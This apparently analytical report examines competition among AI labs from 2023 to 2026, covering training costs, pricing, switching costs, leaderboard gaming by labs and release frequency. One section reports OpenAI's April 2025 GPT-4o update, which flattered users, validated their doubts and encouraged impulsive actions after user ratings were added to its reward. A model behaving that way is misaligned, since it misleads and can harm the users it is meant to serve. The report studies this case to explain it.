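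One reason so many labs could pass GPT-4 is that training a better model came to take less computation. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, by Epoch AI's estimate. DeepSeek trained V3, released 21 months later, with 3.3 × 10^24, less than a sixth as many, and V3 scored about seven points higher. Researchers had found better model designs and training methods in the meantime, and many of them published what they found. A lab that started late could use this work without repeating the failed experiments behind it.

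**DeepSeek's R1.** OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. But o1's results showed other labs that training a model to reason at length was worth the expense. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, let anyone download it, and published a paper explaining how it trained the model.

The method starts with problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely. If four of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, before scaling. The method needs neither human-written solutions nor a second AI model to grade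 the attempts. In DeepSeek's own tests, training an experimental version only in this way raised the share of 2024 AIME problems it solved from 15.6% to 71.0%.

R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, and for the next five weeks DeepSeek had the best model of any company except OpenAI. R1's paper can't be how Google and Anthropic caught up. Both must have started earlier, because Google released a reasoning model the day after R1 and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet only five weeks later. The paper was probably more useful to smaller labs, which could begin from a published method and a strong model.

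**Learning from a rival's answers.** A lab can also train its model on answers from a competitor's model, a technique known as distillation. DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work when it trained smaller models to reason using about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own R1 model. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by those models. Distillation can help a lab get closer to a leader, but it doesn't explain well how Google or Anthropic overtook one, because copied answers mostly teach what the other model can already do.

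**Staff, money and chips.** The shortage of experienced engineers, which Vipra and Korinek thought in 2023 would hold newcomers back, raised engineers' pay but didn't keep them at OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021. Mira Murati, previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in early 2025. Its Inkling-Small model scored 150.2 in July 2026, about the same as GPT-5 eleven months earlier.

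Investors paid for the chips. Amazon committed $8 billion to Anthropic between September 2023 and November 2024. Chip supply also grew quickly. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since. The shortage that had limited OpenAI at GPT-4's launch did not permanently shut out rivals with enough money.

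xAI is the clearest case of a company buying its way close to the front. Elon Musk announced it in July 2023, and within two years it had released Grok 4, which nearly took first place. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train it, over 20 times as many as GPT-4 needed. OpenAI seems to have used far fewer for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. Money let xAI enter the race, but OpenAI apparently got more out of each chip.

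### Models that the labs have not released

These comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the company leading the index may not have the most capable model. Epoch AI points out that labs may hold a model back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Google was in first place for the last 16 days of that period, although OpenAI already had a version of the model that would overtake it. At 14 points a year, a wait of almost four months amounts to about 4.5 points, more than twice the median gain when first place changed hands.

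A lab whose research is behind can still take first place by testing its models for less time before release. Suppose lab A's newest unreleased model is three points better than lab B's, but A waits four months before a release and B waits one. If both labs improve by 14 points a year, A's three extra months of waiting set its released model back 3.5 points relative to B's, so B appears to lead by half a point.

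Something similar may have happened in April 2026, when Anthropic was well behind on the main index but possibly ahead in one of the most dangerous abilities. Its best public model was almost six points, or about five months, behind GPT-5.5 Pro on the main index. But Anthropic had also announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Selected partners were already using it to find and fix bugs before its public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Mantell and Stewart put it at 165 on the cybersecurity index, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 162, but warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

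In November 2026, labs were still privately using stronger models than they had released. Linford reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026) that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by the third day. Other labs could learn that such a model existed, but not how far ahead it was or when Anthropic would release it. A lab deciding whether it has time for a longer round of testing has to guess both.

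## Since 2024: lower prices and products that are easier to use

By late 2024, the leading labs' best released models were hard to tell apart. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) compared their ratings on Chatbot Arena on 4 November 2024. OpenAI's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's and 54 ahead of Anthropic's, so voters would prefer its answers to Google's about 55% of the time and to Anthropic's about 58% of the time. When models are this similar, a customer gives up little by choosing one over another, so a small advantage in price, speed or convenience can move many customers.

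### Price competition between equal suppliers

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the extreme case in 1883. Suppose two labs sell identical models that cost $1 per million tokens to run, and both charge $5. If customers buy 100 million tokens, split evenly, each lab earns $200 above its running costs. If one lab cuts its price to $4.90, it gets every customer and earns $390, while the other earns nothing. The other lab then does best by charging even less. The cuts stop only at $1, where neither lab earns anything towards the cost of training its model.

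Korinek and Vipra thought the market of 2024 was close to this, because many observers said that the leading labs' prices barely covered their running costs. They added that it is hard to tell whether prices are below cost in a young industry with high fixed costs.

Limited chip supply is one reason prices can stay above running costs. If each lab in the example could supply only 60 million tokens, the cheaper one would sell out and the other could still sell 40 million at $5. It would make a $160 profit, so it would have no reason to cut its price to $1. In December 2024 OpenAI complained that it was struggling to find enough computing power for ChatGPT's users, according to Oreskovic and Clifford (2025). Habit and switching costs also keep prices up, because a rival has to be noticeably better or cheaper to win customers over.

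The models also have different strengths, and for difficult work a failure can cost more than the tokens. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, priced a typical agent task in July 2026 at $1.20 per attempt with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and $0.26 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It put the cost of a failure at $17. Suppose the expensive model succeeds in 90% of attempts and the cheaper one in 75%, every failed attempt costs $17, and the buyer retries until the task is done. A finished task then costs an average of $3.22 with the expensive model and $6.01 with the cheaper one. A lab whose model fails less often can charge several times as much per token and keep its customers.

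### The falling price of a given capability

According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), GPT-4 launched at $30 per million input tokens, and less than two years later, in February 2025, Google was selling Gemini 2.0 Flash, which beats GPT-4 on most benchmarks, for $0.10. For customers who needed no more than GPT-4's abilities, the input price had fallen 300-fold.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) measures the trend across the whole market with a hedonic index, a method that economists also use for computers. It estimates how a model's price depends on its capability, speed and other features, then tracks week by week what a model with fixed features would cost. This price fell by 71% a year, so it halved in under seven months. The average price that customers paid per token fell by only 17% a year, because they used most of the savings to buy better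 models.

The same paper finds that labs mostly leave the price of an existing model unchanged. The price of capability falls because new models offer more for the same money, and older models lose customers. This differs from Bertrand's example, in which sellers keep cutting the price of one product.

Over eight days in July 2026, new models from OpenAI, Meta, Moonshot and xAI (by then called SpaceXAI) made near-frontier capability two to three times cheaper, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Anthropic's leading Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, but cost $1.04 per task compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. xAI's Grok 4.5 scored slightly lower and cost $0.31 per task, less than a third as much as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5.

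The timing suggests that competition lowered prices, but it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to technical progress instead. Models have become cheaper to run, and even a monopolist would pass on part of that saving. In the simplest textbook case, with a straight demand curve, a monopolist would pass on half, while sellers in Bertrand's model of price competition would pass on all of it. OpenAI did pass on some savings when it cut prices in 2023, before it had an equal rival.

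Temporary discounts are better evidence that labs are competing for customers. Google launched two of its Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, at half price until 30 November 2026 (Willison 2026). Google can't have expected its running costs to double on 1 December, so it was accepting less money per token to win customers early.

### What the best models cost in 2026

Prices for the top models have fallen much less. The table shows list prices in dollars per million tokens and the cost in cents of a request with 1,000 input and 500 output tokens.

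| Model | Input | Output | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 30 | 60 | 6.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 10 | 50 | 3.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 8 | 40 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, full price | 4 | 20 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 15 | 1.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.035 |

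At per-token prices, this request cost about half as much with the best model of November 2026 as with GPT-4, and less than a hundredth as much with the cheapest models in the table. The price for Fable 5.2 comes from Amplifying's *Coding Models Index*, and most of the others come from Willison.

Some prices rose. A lab that catches up with the leaders can charge prices closer to theirs. In July, Google charged $2 for input and $12 for output with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Carbon's full price is twice as high for input and two-thirds higher for output.

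The price per token is also a worse guide to total cost than it used to be, because reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same list price, but running Artificial Analysis's whole benchmark cost $13,129 with Fable and $5,324 with Astra, according to a chart that Willison reproduced. The cost also depends on the customer's settings. When Willison asked Google's models to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the drawing cost 24 cents with Gemini 4 Hydrogen at its highest effort level and 15 cents with Neon one level lower, even though Hydrogen is cheaper per token.

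Cost per finished task is therefore a better measure. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) compares three models as coding agents, each running in its developer's software.

| Coding agent | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |

Neon did about as well as Fable 5.2 for less than half the cost. On the broader Intelligence Index it came third and cost $6.44 per task, compared with $7.76 for Carbon at full price. These costs can't be compared with the July costs per task because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in between.

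Many customers don't buy the best model. The investor Tunguz found that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, went to models below the top level. The six most popular of these delivered about 77% of the best models' performance for 2.5% of Claude Fable 5's price. OpenRouter's users probably care more about price than most customers, since the service makes it easy to compare models and switch between them. Still, this demand helps explain how a lab can compete without the best model. In the summer of 2026, while its flagship model was late, Google released four cheap, fast Flash models in 106 days, according to Fortune (2026). By then, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026), the contest was to provide the best model at the lowest price.

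### Other ways to win customers

Labs also compete on speed. Korinek and Vipra report that by November 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 models were more than three times as fast as the original and could process 16 times as much text. Neon writes about 110 tokens a second, nearly twice as many as Carbon, and finishes an average benchmark task in 21 minutes, compared with 36 for Carbon.

Free access brings in people who might later pay. Google offers Gemini 4 Hydrogen for free and planned to use it for the AI features in its search engine. For heavier users, Anthropic and OpenAI both offered subscriptions at $100 a month by the spring of 2026, and Gizchina expected Google to match them in *Google Prepares New Gemini AI Subscription Tier Codenamed Neon*. Google had a plan at that price by October. Rivals that charge the same fee can still compete on how much use it includes. But Gizchina reported that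 AI companies were tightening usage limits as demand surged, which again suggests that they were short of chips.

Assistants also gained memory, which lets them use facts from earlier conversations. Voice models such as OpenAI's GPT-Live and Google's Gemini 3.8 Live let people talk to an assistant and interrupt its answers. Links to other software let assistants search the web, run programs or work with a company's files.

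Coding agents seem to have shifted more business revenue between labs than any other product. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (spring 2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue from companies after its coding tool, Claude Code, became popular. OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, then rapidly closed the gap. OpenAI's general models had led the ECI for most of the previous six months, but it was still losing customers to a company with a better coding product.

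### What makes it hard or easy to leave

Some of these improvements also make it harder for users to switch to a competitor. An assistant that remembers a user's job, projects and preferences can give more useful answers than a slightly better model without that information.

Switching models can create extra work for developers. Many search tools store documents as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Embeddings from different models aren't compatible, so a company that changes its embedding model has to process every stored document again. Willison points out that even a company that stays with the same supplier may have to do this, because the supplier is likely to retire the old model eventually. He therefore prefers open-weight models for embeddings, since another company can continue to run them.

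Labs and software companies have also made switching easier. ChatGPT users can export their conversations, and Anthropic lets people import what another assistant has remembered about them. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. Connecting five assistants to 100 programs takes 500 connections without a standard, but only 105 implementations if each assistant and each program supports the same one. A customer who changes assistant can then keep the same connections.

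A lab with few customers benefits more from easy switching than a lab with many, because it has more customers to win and fewer to lose. The rules that Vipra and Korinek proposed in 2023 to make models interchangeable would therefore help smaller labs most.

Frequent changes in which lab leads can make customers less willing to switch. Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month on one lab's model, a rival offers the same quality for 10% less, and switching would cost $6,000 in engineering and testing. Switching would pay for itself after six months. But if the company expects its current supplier to match the rival's price within two months, switching would save at most $2,000 in fees, so staying is cheaper.

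A company that builds its software to work with several models from the start can switch between them at little cost and take advantage of even a short-lived offer. Large customers seem to be doing this. Business leaders told Axios that their IT teams were avoiding long commitments to one model, and technology executives at several Wall Street banks were offering employees a choice of models. Amazon's cloud service sells both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Ordinary users have less reason to prepare for a switch, so loyalty probably protects a lab's chat assistant more than its sales to developers.

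### Competing for votes on Arena

A high position on Chatbot Arena is valuable publicity, and labs have looked for ways to get one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested many versions of a model under hidden names and published only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested 10 between January and March that year.

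Testing many versions can raise a score by luck alone, because votes are a noisy measure. With a typical random error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical entries of the same model would score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, where many of them worked. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

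LMArena, the company that runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It noted that the identical copies' scores were within the normal margin of error. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 entries adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the effect disappears as new votes come in. It also said that its policy, public since March 2024, allowed any company to test several versions. The size of the effect in the researchers' simulation is doubtful. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena also objected that the result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed.

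LMArena is probably right that luck matters less as a model gets more votes. But a lab can also choose the version whose style voters like best, and that advantage lasts. LMArena considers this useful because it helps labs find their best models, but that holds only if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality. Meta's Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, reached second place in a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the public version, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Users who tried the public version were puzzled by Maverick's high rank.

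Labs also receive the questions that Arena visitors ask their models, and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models together. In an experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result may not carry over to human voters because ArenaHard uses an AI judge and only 500 questions.

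This is fairly direct evidence that competition can distort development, since a lab has little reason to test 27 hidden versions on a public ranking unless it wants to beat other labs there. In November 2024 OpenAI took first place from Google on Arena, and Google took it back a day later with another version. Singh and colleagues disclosed that they have an interest in the dispute, because Cohere's models compete on the site. LMArena did not deny that companies could test many versions without publishing all the scores. It promised to mark a new model's score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

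### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

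One of several causes was a new reward in training. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several qualities and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the influence of the main reward that had limited flattery. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.4 from users, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. OpenAI also thought that memory sometimes made the flattery worse.

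Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the release checks tested specifically for flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when users like the model.

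The documented cause is that OpenAI relied on short-term approval as a measure of quality, and its account does not mention rivals. Competition could plausibly explain why OpenAI cared so much about users' approval, but a company without competitors would also want people to use its product more and could make the same mistake.

### OpenAI's code red

On 1 December 2025 Sam Altman responded to competition from Google by declaring a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI staff. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier, overtaking OpenAI's best model, and the Gemini app was gaining on ChatGPT in active users. Altman asked for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told employees to delay other projects, including AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Android Authority's *New ChatGPT features on hold as Gemini chips away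 at OpenAI's lead* (2025) reported that he wanted ChatGPT to be faster and more reliable, to adapt better to each user and to answer a wider range of questions.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the company had declared code reds before this one, when it wanted employees to drop less important tasks and concentrate on one goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). But the Wall Street Journal, in a report that Low (2025) reposted, wrote that OpenAI might be unable to pay for its huge computing contracts if it kept losing ground. The newspaper interpreted the memo as putting popularity with consumers ahead of research.

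The code red is the clearest case of competition changing a lab's products, and most of what Altman asked for would help users. The delay to advertising probably didn't bother them either. The published details of the memo don't show that OpenAI cut any safety tests or made ChatGPT more flattering. The risk is that a company under this much pressure to please users will again treat their approval as proof of quality.

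### Why competition improves some qualities more than others

For most customers, the gains since 2024 have probably far outweighed these harms. A small business can now pay a fraction of a cent for answers that cost it six cents in 2023, and many people pay nothing. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, and a distorted ranking mainly harms people who use it to choose a model.

However, the harms are harder to measure than the prices. Customers can see what a model costs and how quickly it answers, and a company can check whether an agent's code works. Someone who asks for advice about a relationship or an illness often can't tell whether the answer is honest or just pleasant, and may prefer the pleasant one. Competition therefore gives labs a much stronger reason to improve what customers notice than what they don't. OpenAI caught the problem in the April 2025 update because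 the change was large and sudden. A model that became slightly more flattering with each release could please users for much longer before anyone objected.

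## Since late 2024: faster releases and more spending on capability

Customers notice when a model can do work that other models can't, so a lab with close rivals also has a reason to spend more on capability. That reason is stronger when extra spending could change which lab comes first. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, defines competitive pressure as how much a competitor's chance of winning rises when it invests a little more and its rival's investment stays the same.

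Suppose an extra $1 billion of research adds one index point to a lab's next model, and first place is worth $5 billion. Luck also affects the ranking, so a lab that leads by L points comes first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

| Lab's position | Chance of first place | Chance after spending $1 billion more | Value of the extra chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 50% | 73% | $1.16 billion |
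| 6 points behind | 0.2% | 0.7% | $21 million |
| 6 points ahead | 99.8% | 99.9% | $8 million |

Only the lab that starts level with its rival gets its $1 billion back. But the rival can make the same calculation, and if both spend, each is back to a 50% chance of winning and is $1 billion poorer. Both spend anyway, because a lab that held back alone would save $1 billion but lose $1.16 billion in expected winnings. Together they invest more than they would have agreed on, although their customers get better models. Dafoe adds that pressure is low when luck mostly decides the contest, and that some competitors drop out when pressure rises.

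Korinek and Vipra explain that researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the computing power used to train a model and the model's performance. A lab can therefore estimate in advance how much performance will improve if it spends more on computing power.

### The inverted U

Economists have disagreed for decades about whether competition increases innovation. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) describes the two main positions. Joseph Schumpeter argued that competition discourages innovation because it quickly takes away the innovator's profits. Kenneth Arrow replied that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than a competitive firm does, because the new profits partly replace those the monopolist already earns.

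*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combined both effects in one theory. Each industry has two firms, either level in technology or one step apart. Suppose a firm one step ahead earns $100 million a year, and level firms that avoid undercutting each other earn $40 million each. Pulling ahead is worth $60 million a year. If level firms compete so hard that they earn only $5 million each, pulling ahead is worth $95 million. But for a firm that is behind and earns nothing, tougher competition cuts the immediate reward for catching up from $40 million to $5 million.

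The theory gives a formula for each firm's rate of innovation. Here π is the leader's profit, Δ is the share of that profit a level firm would add by pulling ahead, and h is the rate at which a firm that is behind catches up without doing any research:

level firm: n = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

firm that is behind: √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n

Competition is weakest when Δ is one half and strongest when Δ is one. If h is zero, moving from the weakest to the strongest competition raises a level firm's rate by 41% and lowers a trailing firm's rate by 20%.

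The overall effect depends on how many industries are level. Where competition is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate, so most industries stay level, and more competition would lead most firms to innovate more. Where competition is intense, one firm soon pulls ahead in most industries and the other has little reason to catch up, so more competition reduces innovation. As competition increases, innovation therefore rises and then falls, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

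Aghion and colleagues tested this on 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition as one minus the average profit margin. To correct for innovation's own effect on competition, they used policy changes that reached different industries at different times, such as privatisations and the European single market. With and without this correction, they found that innovation rose and then fell as competition increased. In their preferred version, innovation peaks at a profit margin of about 5%, and the fitted curve is 36% below that peak at a margin of 10% and 31% below it at a margin of 1%. Industries whose firms had similar productivity innovated more at every level of competition.

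The inverted U is less certain than the theory behind it. *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”* (Gelman, 2025) reanalysed the data with different methods and found the inverted U again, but only by assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry. *Competition and Innovation* (Hashmi, 2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers, and other researchers found a positive one in Spain. Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 study, and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, but that the relationship is more often positive than negative.

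*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) found in experiments that tougher competition made participants who were level with their rivals invest more in research and made those who were behind invest less, especially over a short time horizon.

### How well the theory fits AI labs

The theory separates how close firms are from how strongly they compete. This distinction helps interpret the end of GPT-4's dominance, when the industry moved from one leader with several followers to a group of almost level firms. In the example with the strongest competition and h at zero, two level firms together innovate nearly five times as often as a leader and a follower do.

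That ratio is too high for AI labs, because it assumes that the leader does no research. In the theory, the follower automatically copies the leader's previous advance whenever the leader makes another, so the leader can never be more than one step ahead. But while OpenAI was in first place on the ECI, it replaced its own leading model eight times, after a median of eight weeks. Rivals also have to do a lot of their own work to catch up, even when they do so quickly, as DeepSeek and Anthropic did when they almost closed the gap to o1 in ten weeks.

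The labs whose models trailed GPT-4 don't seem to have become discouraged either. Epoch AI's score for the best rival model rose from 114.7 for Google's PaLM 2-L in May 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. That is about 15 points a year, as fast as the frontier has moved since, though PaLM 2-L's score is very uncertain. One reason may be that labs and their investors are betting on profits many years away. In the experiments, being behind discouraged people most when they had little time to recover.

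It is also hard to tell which side of the peak the labs are on. The British study measures competition by profit margins, so a lab that loses money because of its research costs would fall beyond the most competitive end of the scale. In a young industry, though, such losses may be an investment in later profits and a poor measure of how hard firms compete today.

The theory also does not predict what kind of research a lab will choose. In the theory, innovation means producing the same thing at lower cost, but a lab can also work on capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that capability no longer clearly separates the top models, and that competitive pressure is therefore shifting towards cost, reliability and usefulness in real work. Close competition may increase total research while moving some of it away from the pursuit of record scores.

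### Releases are more frequent

The table shows the number of days on which each company released at least one model in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, so several models released on the same day count once.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's lead, 14 March 2023 to 28 February 2024 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 29 February 2024 to 28 February 2025 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 21 |
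| March 2025 to February 2026 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 27 |
| March to August 2026 (six months) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

During GPT-4's lead, the three companies together released a model about every five weeks. By 2026 the interval was under two weeks. Early releases are somewhat undercounted because the index has no score for some models of that time, including the first Claude. Google then sped up further. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. In the summer, Google had taken about 15 weeks to release four.

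Labs can release models more often without doing research any faster. A lab whose models improve by 14 points a year can release five, each 2.8 points better than the last, or ten, each 1.4 points better. When the lead is only a point or two, a lab that saves up its improvements for one large release may spend months in second place, so close competition favours small, frequent releases.

OpenAI's behaviour fits this. Korinek and Vipra noticed that the company had repeatedly updated its models shortly after losing first place on Chatbot Arena, for example when Google overtook it in early August 2024. On the ECI, OpenAI has regained first place from another company five times. It took between 16 and 86 days each time, which is rarely long enough to develop a new model.

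### Progress is faster too

ECI scores have risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models, compared with 6 among non-reasoning models. Epoch AI calculated both rates by fitting straight lines to the models that set a record for their type on release. These were 13 reasoning models, up to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), and ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (February 2025).

The slower rate is an average of two very different years. The best score among models without reasoning rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11 points in the following year. Even without reasoning, then, progress became much faster when rivals caught up. Competition would have this effect if it increases effort, but part of the speedup comes from measuring only the best score, which can't rise until a model beats the leader. All the progress that rivals made in 2023 therefore left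 it unchanged.

### Spending on computing power

Labs were increasing their spending on computing long before they had close rivals. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.1-fold a year over the 15 years to 2024, and that spending on it grew about threefold a year. Bogaart and colleagues' figures show that the computing capacity added worldwide grew faster in 2023, when OpenAI was far ahead, than in later years. Some of the later growth may be a delayed response to competition, because chip orders take time to fill. But these totals don't show that close rivals made spending grow faster.

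Competition affects how much risk a lab takes with its spending. A lab has to sign contracts for computing power before it knows how many customers it will have, and if it orders too little in a close contest, a rival may get ahead. Even the labs can't predict their sales well. In spring 2026 Axios cited a report that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future contracts if its revenue did not grow faster. OpenAI had also missed internal targets for revenue and users, while Anthropic had reached its revenue target for the end of 2026 eight months early.

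### What else could explain the acceleration

New training methods, more chips and help from AI in doing research could all have produced faster progress without any change in competition.

The timing fits more than one of these explanations. In its earlier analysis of 149 models, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to around 8 April 2024, six weeks after Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead and five months before the first reasoning models. But the 90% interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and on METR's measure of task length, the acceleration came in October 2024. Only 17 models had set records in this period, too few to date the change precisely.

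Reasoning methods are the explanation for faster progress with the strongest direct evidence. The 6.6-point gain by o1-mini is the largest by any new leader since GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs had not aimed their new training at such conditions. If competition had sped up all research equally, this measure should also have risen faster. However, competing labs may concentrate on the abilities that win customers, and Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data.

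Epoch AI estimates very roughly that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about three times as many as it used for GPT-4. Growth of 4.1-fold a year would have meant about 30 times as many. OpenAI gained 24 points mostly by means other than a larger final training run, though these probably included using a lot of computing power for experiments.

AI's help with research probably came too late to start the acceleration. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that progress sped up at least 18 months before coding assistants made researchers noticeably faster. He also thinks the acceleration may be temporary. Labs initially spent little on the new training methods, so they could increase that spending very quickly, but they can't keep increasing it that fast forever.

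These causes also affect one another. OpenAI might have developed reasoning models even without a close rival, but competition gave other labs a reason to adopt the method within months. Competition may also have led investors to pay for chips sooner.

Internal lab records could help separate the explanations. If competition matters, a lab should move staff or chips to research, or bring a release forward, soon after a rival's unexpected success. Identifying such changes would require the lab's plans from just before that success. If reasoning methods were the main cause, each lab should have sped up when it adopted them, whether or not it had a close rival, and mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check. If chips were the main cause, progress should slow when deliveries are late. Gains from AI assistance should appear first in the labs with the best internal coding agents. These patterns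 are hard to distinguish using public scores because competition, reasoning methods, chip supply and AI assistance all changed within about two years.

For now, competition is a good explanation for why labs release models so often, but new training methods are better supported than competition as an explanation for the models' faster improvement.

### Could one lab pull away again?

The same research could also end the close contest. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a lab uses its best model to help develop the next one. A lab with a better model than its rivals makes faster progress, so its lead grows with each new model. In the extreme case, a model could improve itself without human help, and its developer could dominate the market.

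The loop can widen a lab's lead only if further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly and the loop's gains outweigh everything that helps rivals catch up. Suppose a lab is four points ahead, and rivals recover two points each quarter by learning from its releases and hiring its staff. If the lab's better model adds one extra point to its progress each quarter, the lead falls to three points after one quarter. If the model adds three points, the lead grows to five, and the advantage from having a better model may grow too.

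Google has given two different accounts of how much AI speeds up its research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that, as of October, Google DeepMind had seen no significant acceleration in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Humans still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed the above-trend score of Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and investment in its organisation. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains in an interview published on 29 November.

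Both statements could be true. If research becomes 30% harder each year and AI makes researchers 30% more productive, AI contributes a great deal but progress doesn't speed up. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of work that Google finished after the October report. Still, the report is better evidence, because it compares progress with a measured trend, while "a major factor" could mean almost any amount.

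The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of research speed. Google said in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. Two years later that share was over half, but research had not clearly sped up. If writing code takes up 30% of a project and AI makes that part ten times as fast, the project still takes 73% as long, which makes it only about 1.4 times as fast overall. Researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for chips to run them and interpret the results.

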